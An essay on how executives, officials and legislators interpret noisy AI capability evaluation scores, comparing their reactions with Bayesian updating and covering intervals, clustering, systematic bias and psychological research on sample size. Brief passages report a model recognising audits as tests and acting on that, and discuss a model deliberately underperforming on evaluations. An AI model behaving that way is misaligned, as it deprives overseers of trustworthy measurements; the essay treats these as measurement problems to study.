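# How decision-makers read uncertain AI evaluation results: over- and underreaction measured against Bayesian updating

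## Capability evaluations and the people who act on them

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do and produces a score. Dangerous-capability evaluations test for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Developers test their own models, and outside groups and government institutes also test them. Laboratory executives use the results to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards, officials use them to decide what to buy, and legislators use them to decide what to regulate. The term "decision-maker" covers all three groups.

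Every AI evaluation score has a margin of error, often a wide one. In experiments on other topics, people have read too much into small samples, learned too little from large ones and discounted evidence that conflicts with their beliefs. Researchers identify these errors by comparing people's reactions with Bayesian updating, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new data arrive. Whether people make the same errors in decisions about AI depends on what an evaluation score is, who reads it and what they do with it.

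### From tasks to a score

An evaluator assembles a set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or simulated break-ins. The model attempts each task one or more times. A program, a human expert or another model marks each attempt, usually as a pass or a fail, and the evaluator averages the marks. A model that passes 30 of 50 tasks scores 60%.

A score of 60% on 50 tasks describes how a model did on those tasks on one occasion. Most readers want to know how well the model does on tasks of that kind, and another sample of 50 would have given a somewhat different figure. Models also vary from one attempt to the next, because they usually pick their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), a paper that introduces a software library for comparing evaluations, therefore treats an evaluation as an experiment whose result is a noisy estimate of an underlying quantity. When one model takes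 the same test twice, its two scores can differ by more than the published gap between two rival models.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two readings of a score in *New Report*, its February 2026 announcement of a guidance document on benchmark statistics. "Benchmark accuracy" means performance on the fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" means performance across the wider universe of similar questions. In NIST's analysis of 22 models, margins of error are wider for generalized accuracy because they account for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ reliably on the benchmark without differing reliably on the kind of task it represents. Evaluators often publish one percentage without saying which accuracy they mean.

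Tests with equal scores can also differ in how their results vary. One set of models that NIST examined averaged roughly 83% on both word problems about simple tables and a test of logical fallacies. On the table problems, the models tended to get a given question consistently right or wrong, and results differed a good deal between questions. On the fallacy test, results for the same question were more mixed. To make the score more precise, an evaluator mainly needs more questions for the table problems, while repeated attempts help more for the fallacy test.

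### Two kinds of interval, two kinds of error

If a model passes 30 of 50 tasks, the usual textbook formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74% for its true score. The 95% means that if many evaluators each drew 50 tasks and applied the formula, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true score. It does not mean that the true score has a 95% probability of lying between 46% and 74%.

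A credible interval is a range that holds the true value with a stated probability, given a model of how the data arose and a prior, which is a probability distribution expressing the reader's beliefs before seeing the data. Two readers can reason correctly from the same data and get different intervals because their priors differ. If a model passes 30 of 50 tasks, a reader who started out treating every true score from 0 to 100% as equally likely gets a 95% credible interval of about 46% to 72%, almost the same as the confidence interval. Another reader has watched earlier models pass about 40% of such tasks and gives that experience as much weight as the 50 new results. That reader's 95% credible interval is about 40% to 60%, centered on 50%.

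Intervals of either kind ordinarily cover sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of tasks, attempts or people, but even this is easy to miscalculate. Suppose the model gets the same result every time it attempts a given task. If an analyst runs each of the 50 tasks ten times and treats the 500 results as independent, the interval is 56% to 64%. But the extra 450 runs add no information about other tasks of the kind, so the right interval for performance on such tasks is still 46% to 74%. *evalci* warns that, because of this mistake, correct standard errors (the usual measure of sampling error) can be more than three times the ones that evaluators typically report.

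Many evaluation scores have been reported without error bars. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which set out statistical methods for testing language models, Miller (2024) wrote that error bars were still "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer tests. Official guidance is recent. NIST described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" in its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors with their scores.

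Systematic error is error that more of the same data does not remove. The tasks may be unlike the work that matters. The evaluator may also fail to draw out what the model can do, a problem known as weak elicitation. On the page where it logs changes to its safety policy, the AI developer Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. A model may also recognise the test. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the company's finding that in 43% of automated audit transcripts its model Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. Those audits concern behaviour rather than ability, and cheema complains that Anthropic offers little estimate of the effect's size or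 direction. The worst case for a capability score is a model that underperforms on purpose. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that every statement about such a model's abilities then carries an error that nobody can measure.

The two kinds of error can differ greatly in size. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked a well-known measure that rates models by how long the tasks they can complete take a human. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the variation between people would shift the results by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

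### Who receives the results, and in what form

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, gives the most detailed public account of how an evaluation result moves through a company. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report that combines evaluation results with descriptions of possible threats and the safeguards against them. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. The board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, receive the report along with the internal criticism, and the Trust also gets regular briefings that cover capability evaluations. At least 200 employees see the full text, while the public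 version is redacted.

Risk reports and system cards are long. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a chapter of more than sixty pages on a single threat, a model that works against its operators. System cards, which developers publish with a new model, can be even longer. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a regular reviewer of system cards admits to skipping parts of a 319-page one. This is an anecdote about one reader, but that reader is unusually committed.

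Busy readers are likely to rely on an evaluation report's summary, where words replace many of the numbers. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, places the model above one threshold for biological and chemical weapons and below the next. It describes the model's ability to do AI research as "at or slightly above" that of an earlier model and "far from" replacing the company's own researchers. It gives no uncertainty ranges for these conclusions.

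Trend charts are the most widely shared evaluation results. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost one chart from METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, and publications that cover AI regularly cite it. METR also intends its work for official use, and its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes all its main lines of work as contributing to company risk management and government risk tracking.

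Governments encounter AI evaluation results in procurement and regulation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has agreed to support AI evaluation when federal agencies buy systems. Company safety policies like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, as the research institute GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) warns public officials against treating an excellent benchmark result as a sign that a system will be reliable in an institution, since leading systems still fail at some tasks that look simple.

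### What hangs on a score

Safety policies tie results to action through capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer's policy or a rule requires further safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which provides for "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" set to trigger before a model can reach the critical level between two rounds of testing. Such a threshold turns a continuous, uncertain quantity into a yes or a no. If a score falls just below the threshold but its uncertainty interval extends well above it, someone has to decide how to interpret the result.

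Often no single score settles whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show this. Some older tests have also saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that the scores no longer register improvement. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing the August risk report, that this has happened to the company's clearest evaluations. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

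In early 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Most of the relevant tests were saturated, so the company relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff, as METR recounts in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of the workforce and had all given the same answer, a 95% confidence interval would still have allowed for about a fifth of the workforce to disagree. In its original review, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, the framing of the questions and a summary that counted one missing answer as a "no". It judged the survey to be little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

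By the autumn the question had become how fast Anthropic's models were improving. One of the company's thresholds concerns a doubling of the rate of progress, "observed or expected" in substance, that AI's own contribution to research could plausibly explain. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside the company. Their central estimate, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), was that benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025; the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so a reader who looked only at the interval would have missed the lower part of the range. (In a securities filing that November, Anthropic declared the threshold met, on the strength of what it expected from future models.)

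Outsiders could check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The two organisations interpreted the evidence differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's August conclusion that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

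### The standard and the argument

Disagreement of that kind does not show that anyone made a mistake. The Bayesian benchmark is the posterior, meaning the beliefs a reader should hold after seeing the data. To calculate it with Bayes' rule, somebody must first state a prior, the data and a model of how the data arose. In the example of the 50 tasks, the reader who had expected 40% should centre their estimate on 50%, so moving to 58% would be overreaction and moving to 43% would be underreaction. For the reader with no prior view, 58% would be very nearly right.

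How much a decision-maker should update also depends on how far they trust the test. Someone who barely revises their view after a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation may be stubborn, or may believe that the evaluator elicited the model's abilities poorly. If that belief is reasonable, a small revision is correct under Bayesian updating. Showing that someone underreacted therefore requires knowing what they thought of the test, which published decisions seldom reveal.

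Bayesian updating is therefore a yardstick. Nothing in the rule implies that people fall short of it, or in which direction; predictions of error have to come from experiments on people. The case for expecting trouble with AI evaluations rests on four premises:

1. People misjudge how informative samples are, and so depart from the Bayesian benchmark in ways that experiments can identify.
2. Charts that show intervals do not cure this.
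3. Decision-makers share the fault, in spite of their training and responsibilities.
4. AI evaluation results present the conditions that bring it out.

If all four hold, we can reasonably infer that decision-makers misread evaluation results in predictable ways. This is still an inference, because people might treat a model's score differently from an opinion poll or a medical trial.

The first three premises are about people, and experiments can test them. The fourth is largely about documents, and the record of 2026 gives it some support: a risk judgement rested on a survey of 16 people, summaries gave verdicts instead of ranges, and the readers include companies with a commercial stake in the answer. But some evaluations include thousands of scored attempts, and if people overreact to small samples and underreact to large ones, the premise predicts opposite errors for different tests.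 The claim that decision-makers misread evaluations is too vague to check until someone specifies the sample size and the strength of the prior.

Most of the relevant experiments study individuals, so their findings may not apply to a laboratory, where a decision passes through drafters, critics, executives and sometimes an outside reviewer. Review can catch errors, as it did when METR found the miscounted answer. But it can also spread an error if everyone works from the same summary, and it depends on somebody asking for it. The Next Web noted that Anthropic's Trust had the power to demand an outside review of the risk reports but had not used it.

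The most direct evidence would come from testing decision-makers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes something close to this, with tests of whether the decision-maker understands the purpose of the decision and the consequences of getting it wrong. In the paper's worked example, the section on whether the decision-maker has that understanding does not yet contain a claim or a supporting argument.

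## How far a new score should move a reader

Testing whether decision-makers react correctly to a score requires knowing how far Bayesian updating would move their beliefs. The calculation is short enough to do by hand when the score is a count of passes and fails.

### Adding up passes and fails

Suppose a reader wants to know what share of a certain type of task a new model can complete. Earlier models completed about 20%, so the reader expects something similar but wouldn't be very surprised by 10% or 35%. Statisticians often describe such a belief with a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 100% whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and it gets narrower as *a* + *b* grows. This reader's prior is Beta(4, 16), which has a mean of 4/20, or 20%, and puts 95% of its probability between about 6% and 40%.

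The model now attempts *n* tasks and passes *s* of them. If the tasks are independent and the model has the same chance of passing each one, Bayes' rule turns the prior into this posterior:

$$\text{Beta}(a,\; b) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{Beta}(a + s,\; b + n - s)$$

The update adds passes to the first number and fails to the second. This works because the prior curve is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$, where $\theta$ is the true pass rate, and the probability of $s$ passes in $n$ tasks is proportional to $\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, so the exponents add. A prior of Beta(4, 16) therefore counts for as much as 20 earlier tasks, of which the model passed four.

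Kim, Kayongo and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data*, work through a case with a weaker prior. Someone guesses that 10% of residents in US assisted-living centres have dementia, and the guess is worth about as much as having observed ten residents. Records then show that 420 of 1,000 residents have it. The prior of Beta(2, 10) becomes Beta(422, 590), with a mean just under 42%, and the original guess has almost no influence left. (Kim and colleagues match the guess to the peak of the curve instead of its mean, which is why the prior is Beta(2, 10) and not Beta(1, 9).)

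### The same update as a ratio of variances

Many evaluation results are not simple counts. For averages of partial marks, or estimates that come out of a statistical model, researchers usually treat both the prior and the sampling error as normal (bell-shaped) curves. The update then takes this form:

$$\text{posterior mean} = \text{prior mean} + k \times (\text{score} - \text{prior mean})$$

$$k = \frac{\text{prior variance}}{\text{prior variance} + \text{data variance}}$$

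Variance, the square of the standard deviation (SD), measures how spread out a belief or an estimate is. The updating weight *k* is how far the reader should move from the prior mean toward the new estimate, as a share of the distance between them. It is close to 1 when the reader knew little and the test was precise, and close to 0 when the reader knew a lot and the test was noisy.

The calculation is short, as an opinion-poll example from Kim and colleagues shows. A reader thinks a candidate's figure is 51%, with a 95% range from 47% to 55%, and then sees a poll that puts it at 60%, with a range from 57% to 63%. The ranges extend 4 and 3 points on either side of their centers. The squares of those distances are 16 and 9, so *k* = 16/(16 + 9) = 0.64, and the reader should move 0.64 of the nine points from 51% to 60%, which gives about 57%. The new 95% range runs from 54% to 59%, narrower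 than either original range.

For the Beta update, *k* is *n*/(*n* + *a* + *b*), the number of new tasks divided by the sum of that number and the number of tasks the prior is equivalent to. This equals the ratio of variances if the data variance is the average expected under the prior. Many people would instead use the standard error printed next to the score, which can give a different *k*. For a score of 20 out of 40 and a prior of Beta(4, 16), the Beta update gives *k* = 0.67, while the printed standard error gives 0.55.

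The shortcut fails altogether with extreme scores. If a model fails all of 20 tasks, the textbook standard error is zero, *k* becomes 1, and the shortcut implies that the reader should be certain the model can never pass. The Beta update takes the same reader from 20% to 10%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the textbook method on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions with known true pass rates. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend an older correction, the Wilson interval, or the posterior Beta(1 + passes, 1 + fails), which is the Beta update for a reader who started with no view.

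### One reader, two tests

The reader with the Beta(4, 16) prior now sees a score of 50%. In one case the model passed 20 of 40 tasks, and in the other it passed 2,000 of 4,000. Both times, the reader revises their estimate from 20% to 45%.

| | 20 of 40 tasks | 2,000 of 4,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior | Beta(24, 36) | Beta(2004, 2016) |
| Posterior mean | 40% | 49.9% |
| 95% credible interval | 28% to 53% | 48.3% to 51.4% |
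| Bayesian *k* | 0.67 | 0.995 |
| Reader's *k* after moving to 45% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Reader's error | overreaction | underreaction |

The reader's estimate is about five points too high after the small test and about five points too low after the large one. Both errors come from variance neglect. The reader treats every test as if it had 100 tasks, and moving to 45% would be right only for a test of that size, since 100/(100 + 20) is 0.83.

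A researcher who pooled the answers from the two tests could miss this error, because the Bayesian weights average 0.83 and so do the reader's. The reader would look like an almost perfect Bayesian. To find the error, the researcher has to vary the sample size and analyze the results for each size separately.

### Where a belief sits and how wide it is

So far the comparison has concerned the mean of the reader's belief. A belief also has a spread, which is the range of values the reader considers plausible, and a reader can get one right and the other wrong. Overreaction and underreaction are errors in the mean. Overconfidence means that the reader's spread is narrower than that of the Bayesian posterior.

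Overreaction and overconfidence can occur separately, though they are easy to confuse because both sound like taking a result too seriously. Someone who sees 2,000 passes in 4,000 tasks and becomes sure that the true rate is between 44.5% and 45.5% has underreacted but is overconfident. Someone who moves to 45% after seeing 20 passes in 40 tasks, and still considers anything from 15% to 75% plausible, has overreacted but is underconfident.

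When a decision depends on a threshold, the spread of a reader's estimate can matter as much as its mean. After the 40-task test, a Bayesian reader would put the chance that the true pass rate is above 50% at about 6%. A reader with the correct mean of 40% but half the correct SD would put it below 0.1%, and one with twice the correct SD would put it at about 21%. If a capability threshold is set at 50%, these three readers would judge the risk quite differently, although all would give 40% as their best guess.

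Experiments therefore score the mean and the variance separately. Kim and colleagues counted a mean as close if it was within two percentage points of the Bayesian one, and a variance if it was within 10%. Their participants came closer on the mean than on the variance. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found that development officials' and researchers' ranges were 31% narrower than a Bayesian's. Neither result alone is enough to tell whether people moved too far.

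### The measures that experiments use

The most direct measure is *k*. An experimenter asks for a prior, shows a result, asks for a posterior, and divides the distance the reader moved by the distance between the prior mean and the result. *k* becomes unreliable when the result is close to the prior mean. If the prior mean is 49% and the score is 50%, raising the posterior mean from 49% to 50% changes *k* from 0 to 1. Vivalt and Coville avoided this by generally setting hypothetical results two points above or below each participant's prediction.

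A reader's *k* can also be too high because they gave the new data too much weight or their own prior too little. After the 40-task test, the reader who moved to 45% may have treated the 40 tasks as 100, or may have counted them correctly but treated a prior equivalent to 20 tasks as if it were equivalent to eight. Both errors give an estimate of 45%, but inflating the data would leave the reader with an SD of 4.5 points, while discounting the prior would leave them with 7.1. The Bayesian figure is 6.3.

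Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, used this fact to separate the two errors in individual people. They asked participants to draw distributions before and after seeing coloured chips from a bag. For each person, they then estimated the weight given to the stated prior and the weight given to the chips. A Bayesian would give both a weight of 1.

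For questions with two possible answers, economists have long used a regression that David Grether introduced in 1980. Suppose a model is either strong, and passes 60% of tasks, or weak, and passes 40%. A reader gives it a 20% chance of being strong, which is odds of 1 to 4. The model then passes 7 of 10 tasks. That result is about 5.1 times as likely from a strong model as from a weak one, a figure that statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which gives odds of about 1.27 to 1, or a 56% chance that the model is strong. Grether's version adds an exponent to each part:

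$$\text{posterior odds} = (\text{likelihood ratio})^{c} \times (\text{prior odds})^{d}$$

When *c* and *d* are both 1, the equation is Bayes' rule. If *c* is 0.5, the reader underweights the evidence and ends up at 36%. If *d* is 0.5 instead, the reader underweights the prior and ends up at 72%. Taking logarithms makes the equation linear, so a researcher with many answers can estimate both exponents by ordinary regression.

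A single estimate of *c* can still hide opposite errors, just as an average *k* can. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) models people who perceive the strength of evidence imprecisely. In the model, people put less weight on evidence as it gets stronger, so the same person has a *c* above 1 for weak signals and below 1 for strong ones.

The likelihood ratio also shows when a large test is weak evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a safety test in which 520 hostile prompts produce no harmful output. A reader is deciding between two possible rates of harmful output and starts with a 50% belief in the higher one. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the clean result should lower that belief to about 7%. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the likelihood ratio is 0.77 and the belief should fall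 only to about 44%, so a reader who barely reacts to the result is responding correctly.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence combines errors of location and spread in one number. It measures how much information a reader's distribution loses when it stands in for the Bayesian posterior. For two normal curves, with the subscript B for the Bayesian posterior and R for the reader's, the formula is:

$$D = \ln\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_B} + \frac{\sigma_B^2 + (\mu_B - \mu_R)^2}{2\sigma_R^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

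Here $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma$ an SD. The divergence is zero if the two curves are identical. If the reader's mean equals the Bayesian mean, the divergence is 0.32 when the reader's SD is twice the Bayesian SD and 0.81 when it is half, so in this form the measure penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence.

The drawback is that the same error in the mean produces a much larger divergence when the sample is large. If the reader who moved to 45% both times also got the spread right each time, their divergence is about 0.3 after the 40-task test and about 19 after the 4,000-task test, although the error in the mean was about five points in both cases. The Bayesian posterior after 4,000 tasks is so narrow that a small error puts the reader far outside it. Kim and colleagues warned about this sensitivity and analysed the logarithm of the divergence to limit the influence of extreme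 answers. A higher divergence for large samples is therefore weak evidence that people handle them worse, unless the *k* values support the same conclusion.

### When 4,000 tasks are worth fewer

All these measures compare the reader with a Bayesian posterior, which is only as good as the statistical model behind it. The Beta update assumes that tasks are independent, but real evaluations often contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage or several attempts to break into the same simulated network. An AI model that fails one task in a group will probably fail others, so each extra task adds less information than an unrelated one would.

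Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent tasks that would carry the same information. For groups of *m* tasks, with a correlation of *ρ* between results in the same group, it is:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Even a weak correlation reduces a test's effective size substantially when the groups are big. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the effective size is 29% of the nominal size.

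Miller used clustered standard errors on real tests of Anthropic models. These start from the ordinary standard error and add a term for every pair of questions in the same group, which is positive when the model did better than average on both or worse than average on both. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and its clustered one was 1.34, about 3.05 times as large. Precision depends on the square root of sample size, so the test was only as precise as one with 9,622 divided by 3.05 squared, or roughly 1,030, independent questions. For a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages, the effective sample size fell from 2,500 questions to about 710. In another reading test, with fewer questions per passage, the reduction was small.

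Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow when a test had few questions. They prefer a Bayesian model in which each group of questions has its own pass rate, which varies around the overall rate.

The reader who moved to 45% would still have underreacted if the 4,000 tasks were as strongly clustered as those in DROP. The tasks would then be worth about 430 independent ones, which would lower the Bayesian *k* from 0.995 to 0.96 and the posterior mean to 48.7%. An estimate of 45% would be correct only if the tasks were worth 100 independent ones. Correlation matters more for the small test. If its 40 tasks came in eight groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they would be worth about 13 independent ones. The right estimate would then be 32%, and the reader's overreaction would be more than twice as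 large as it first appeared.

The data variance also depends on which accuracy the reader has in mind. Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on only the fixed questions in a test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* reports that the usual formula gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. The right *k* is therefore higher than the formula suggests.

### Error that a bigger test does not shrink

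Systematic error has a much larger effect. Suppose a reader's prior has an SD of 10 points and a large benchmark has a sampling SD of 1 point. Then *k* is 100/(100 + 1), or 0.99, and the reader should adopt the score almost entirely. But suppose the reader also thinks that the benchmark could be off in either direction, by an amount with an SD of 10 points. That uncertainty belongs in the data variance too:

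$$k = \frac{\text{prior variance}}{\text{prior variance} + \text{sampling variance} + \text{systematic variance}} = \frac{100}{100 + 1 + 100} \approx 0.50$$

The reader should now move only halfway toward the new score. Their final SD should be about 7 points, compared with 1 point in the calculation without systematic error. Adding tasks does not help, because it reduces only the sampling variance, which was already tiny, and even an infinitely large benchmark would leave *k* at 0.50.

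An SD of 10 points is a reasonable guess. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a METR study, examined a popular programming test in which an automatic grader decides whether a model has fixed a software fault. Four maintainers of such software reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who had written them. After adjustment for the maintainers' inconsistency, the automatic scores were on average 24.2 points higher than the share of fixes the maintainers would have accepted, with a standard error of 2.7. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make the estimate of this gap more precise without reducing the gap itself.

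A reader who knows about a gap can subtract it from the score, but doubt about its size for the model in question lowers *k*. In the METR study, the gap was 24.2 points for all five models together, 20.6 for those that had been the best at their release, and 34.9 without the adjustment for inconsistency. The newest of those models dates from 2025, and METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the maintainers' objections, so a reader applying the correction to a later model has to guess how large it should be.

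Sometimes even the direction of the error is unclear. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates from an audit that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, are broken. Some of these tasks lower scores because their tests are so strict that they reject working solutions, while others raise scores because their tests check so little that incomplete solutions pass. Leading models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, with a sampling margin of about 3 points either way. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the pass rate on the sound ones could be anywhere from 72% to 100%, depending on how many of the broken tasks the models passed.

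Differences between settings have a similar effect. In the full version of Vivalt and Coville's model, the data variance includes the variation in a programme's true effect from place to place. A bigger study in one place cannot reduce this part of the variance, but several studies in different places can, because their differences average out. Similarly, an AI model could be tested in several evaluations with different tasks and graders. This would not remove a flaw that all the evaluations share, such as the model recognising tests and performing below its ability.

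This largely answers the charge that the reader underreacted to the 4,000-task test. An estimate of 45% is correct if the reader believes the test could be off by an amount with an SD of just under 4 points, which is a modest doubt given the 24-point gap measured on a well-known benchmark. The same doubt makes the reaction to the 40-task test look worse, because it lowers the correct estimate there from 40% to about 38%. Correlated tasks and uncertain bias both lower the right *k*, so accounting for them can justify an apparent underreaction but makes an overreaction larger.

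However, if a reader has reason to think that the evaluator didn't elicit all that the model can do, the reader should correct the score upwards before updating. Someone who expects a shortfall of 10 points and sees a score of 50% should treat it as 60%, with extra variance for the uncertainty about the shortfall. That reader could rightly end up above 50%, with an apparent *k* greater than 1. This is plausible in dangerous-capability evaluations, where weak elicitation is a persistent worry.

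### What an experiment has to rule out

To call a small reaction an error, an experimenter needs to know the reader's whole prior distribution. Howe and colleagues point out that when a researcher has only a person's best guess and one result, a weak reaction could mean that the person underweighted the data or that their prior was stronger than the researcher assumed. Participants may also distrust the starting figure they were given. Two priors with the same mean can justify different reactions. For example, two people may both estimate that, on average, one-third of the balls in an urn are red. After drawing one red ball, the person who thinks the urn is either mostly red or mostly blue should raise that estimate to over 70%, while the person who expects a fairly even mixture should raise it to 43%.

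The experimenter also has to settle what participants believe about the data. Vivalt and Coville told participants that the new results came from replications of studies on the same programme, and left out details that might suggest differences between settings. When asked to explain their answers, very few participants mentioned context. Kim and colleagues modelled the data as independent observations, as credible as the participant's own prior, and afterwards asked participants how likely they thought it was that someone had manipulated the figures.

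The algebra shows how closely distrust can resemble a failure to appreciate a large sample. Vivalt and Coville represent variance neglect by adding a term, λ, to the data variance:

$$k = \frac{\text{prior variance}}{\text{prior variance} + (\text{data variance} + \lambda)}$$

A positive λ enters the formula in the same place as a systematic variance would. It also makes *k* less sensitive to the width of the confidence interval, which researchers treat as the sign of variance neglect. Nobody could tell from the numbers alone whether a reader is ignoring precision or allowing sensibly for bias.

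Distrust of the test cannot justify a negative λ, which means that the reader treats an imprecise result as more precise than it is. The most informative design therefore elicits a full prior from everyone, then shows randomly assigned groups the same score, with a small sample for some groups and a large one for others. If people move too far on the small sample and too little on the large one, doubts about the test can explain only the underreaction to the large sample.

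Researchers who study real decisions about AI models can rarely assign sample sizes at random. But before the results arrive, they could ask decision-makers to write down the score they expect, a range around it, and how far off they think the test might be.

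## Errors about sample size and the strength of evidence

Psychologists began comparing people's reactions to samples with Bayes' rule in the 1960s. By the early 1970s, some studies had found that people concluded far too much from a few observations, while others had found that they concluded too little from many. These findings seemed to contradict each other.

### Too much from a few observations

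Tversky and Kahneman (1982), in *Belief in the law of small numbers*, first published in 1971, asked people at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association to imagine an experiment on 20 people that had given a statistically significant result, a little over two standard errors from zero (*z* = 2.23). If the researcher tested 10 more people, how likely was it that the new group, taken alone, would also give a significant result on a more lenient, one-tailed test? The median answer was 85%, which is too high, even though the respondents' training should have helped them avoid the error.

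The right answer is about 47%, assuming the true effect is exactly as large as the first experiment suggested. A group half the size would then give a *z* of 2.23 × √(10/20), or 1.58, on average, and the lenient test requires 1.64. The researcher would need about 29 new people to have an 85% chance, so the typical respondent treated a group of 10 as if it were nearly three times as large.

The law of large numbers is a theorem that the average of a random sample approaches the population average as the sample grows. Belief in the law of small numbers is the mistaken expectation that even a handful of observations will resemble the population they come from. This error about how samples behave leads to overreaction, because someone who thinks small samples nearly always mirror the population has good reason to trust one. The error also appears when people aren't drawing conclusions from data.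 Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, paid participants for accuracy and found that they exaggerated how often short runs of coin flips would balance between heads and tails.

### Too little from many

The psychologist Ward Edwards gave the standard example of the opposite error in 1968. One bag holds 700 red and 300 blue poker chips, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. How likely is it that this is the mostly red bag?

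Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the result changes even odds to (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. Edwards reported that people typically answered between 70% and 80%. An answer of 70% would be correct after a single red chip.

Edwards used the term conservatism for people's tendency to revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough. Later experiments mostly showed the same pattern. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) surveyed the research on such tasks and found that underinference, or treating evidence as weaker than it is, was by far the most common bias. In an experiment by Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025), participants behaved as if they had missed 28% of the signals.

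*A Model of Non-Belief in the Law of Large Numbers* (Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond, 2014) proposes a possible cause of conservatism. It starts from answers that Kahneman and Tversky collected in 1972 about a fair coin. Whether the coin was flipped 10, 100 or 1,000 times, the median participant gave it about a 20% chance of landing heads between 45% and 55% of the time. That is close to the correct figure of 25% for 10 flips, but the correct figure is 73% for 100 flips and over 99% for 1,000. Participants also put the chance of 75% to 85% heads at about 5%, although that result is practically impossible with 1,000 flips.

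In the model, a non-believer who knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time still expects each sample to have its own rate, which averages 60% across samples. When the coin's rate is unknown, a large sample therefore lets them estimate that sample's rate very precisely but teaches them little about the coin's. Suppose an AI model's true pass rate is either 60% or 40%, and a reader thinks both equally likely. Let the sample rates that a non-believer imagines follow Beta(6, 4) in the first case and Beta(4, 6) in the second, which is roughly the spread that the coin answers imply. If the AI model passes 2,400 of 4,000 tasks, a Bayesian is almost certain that the true rate is 60%. The non-believer is only 69% sure, and would stay at about 69% after another million tasks with the same pass rate.

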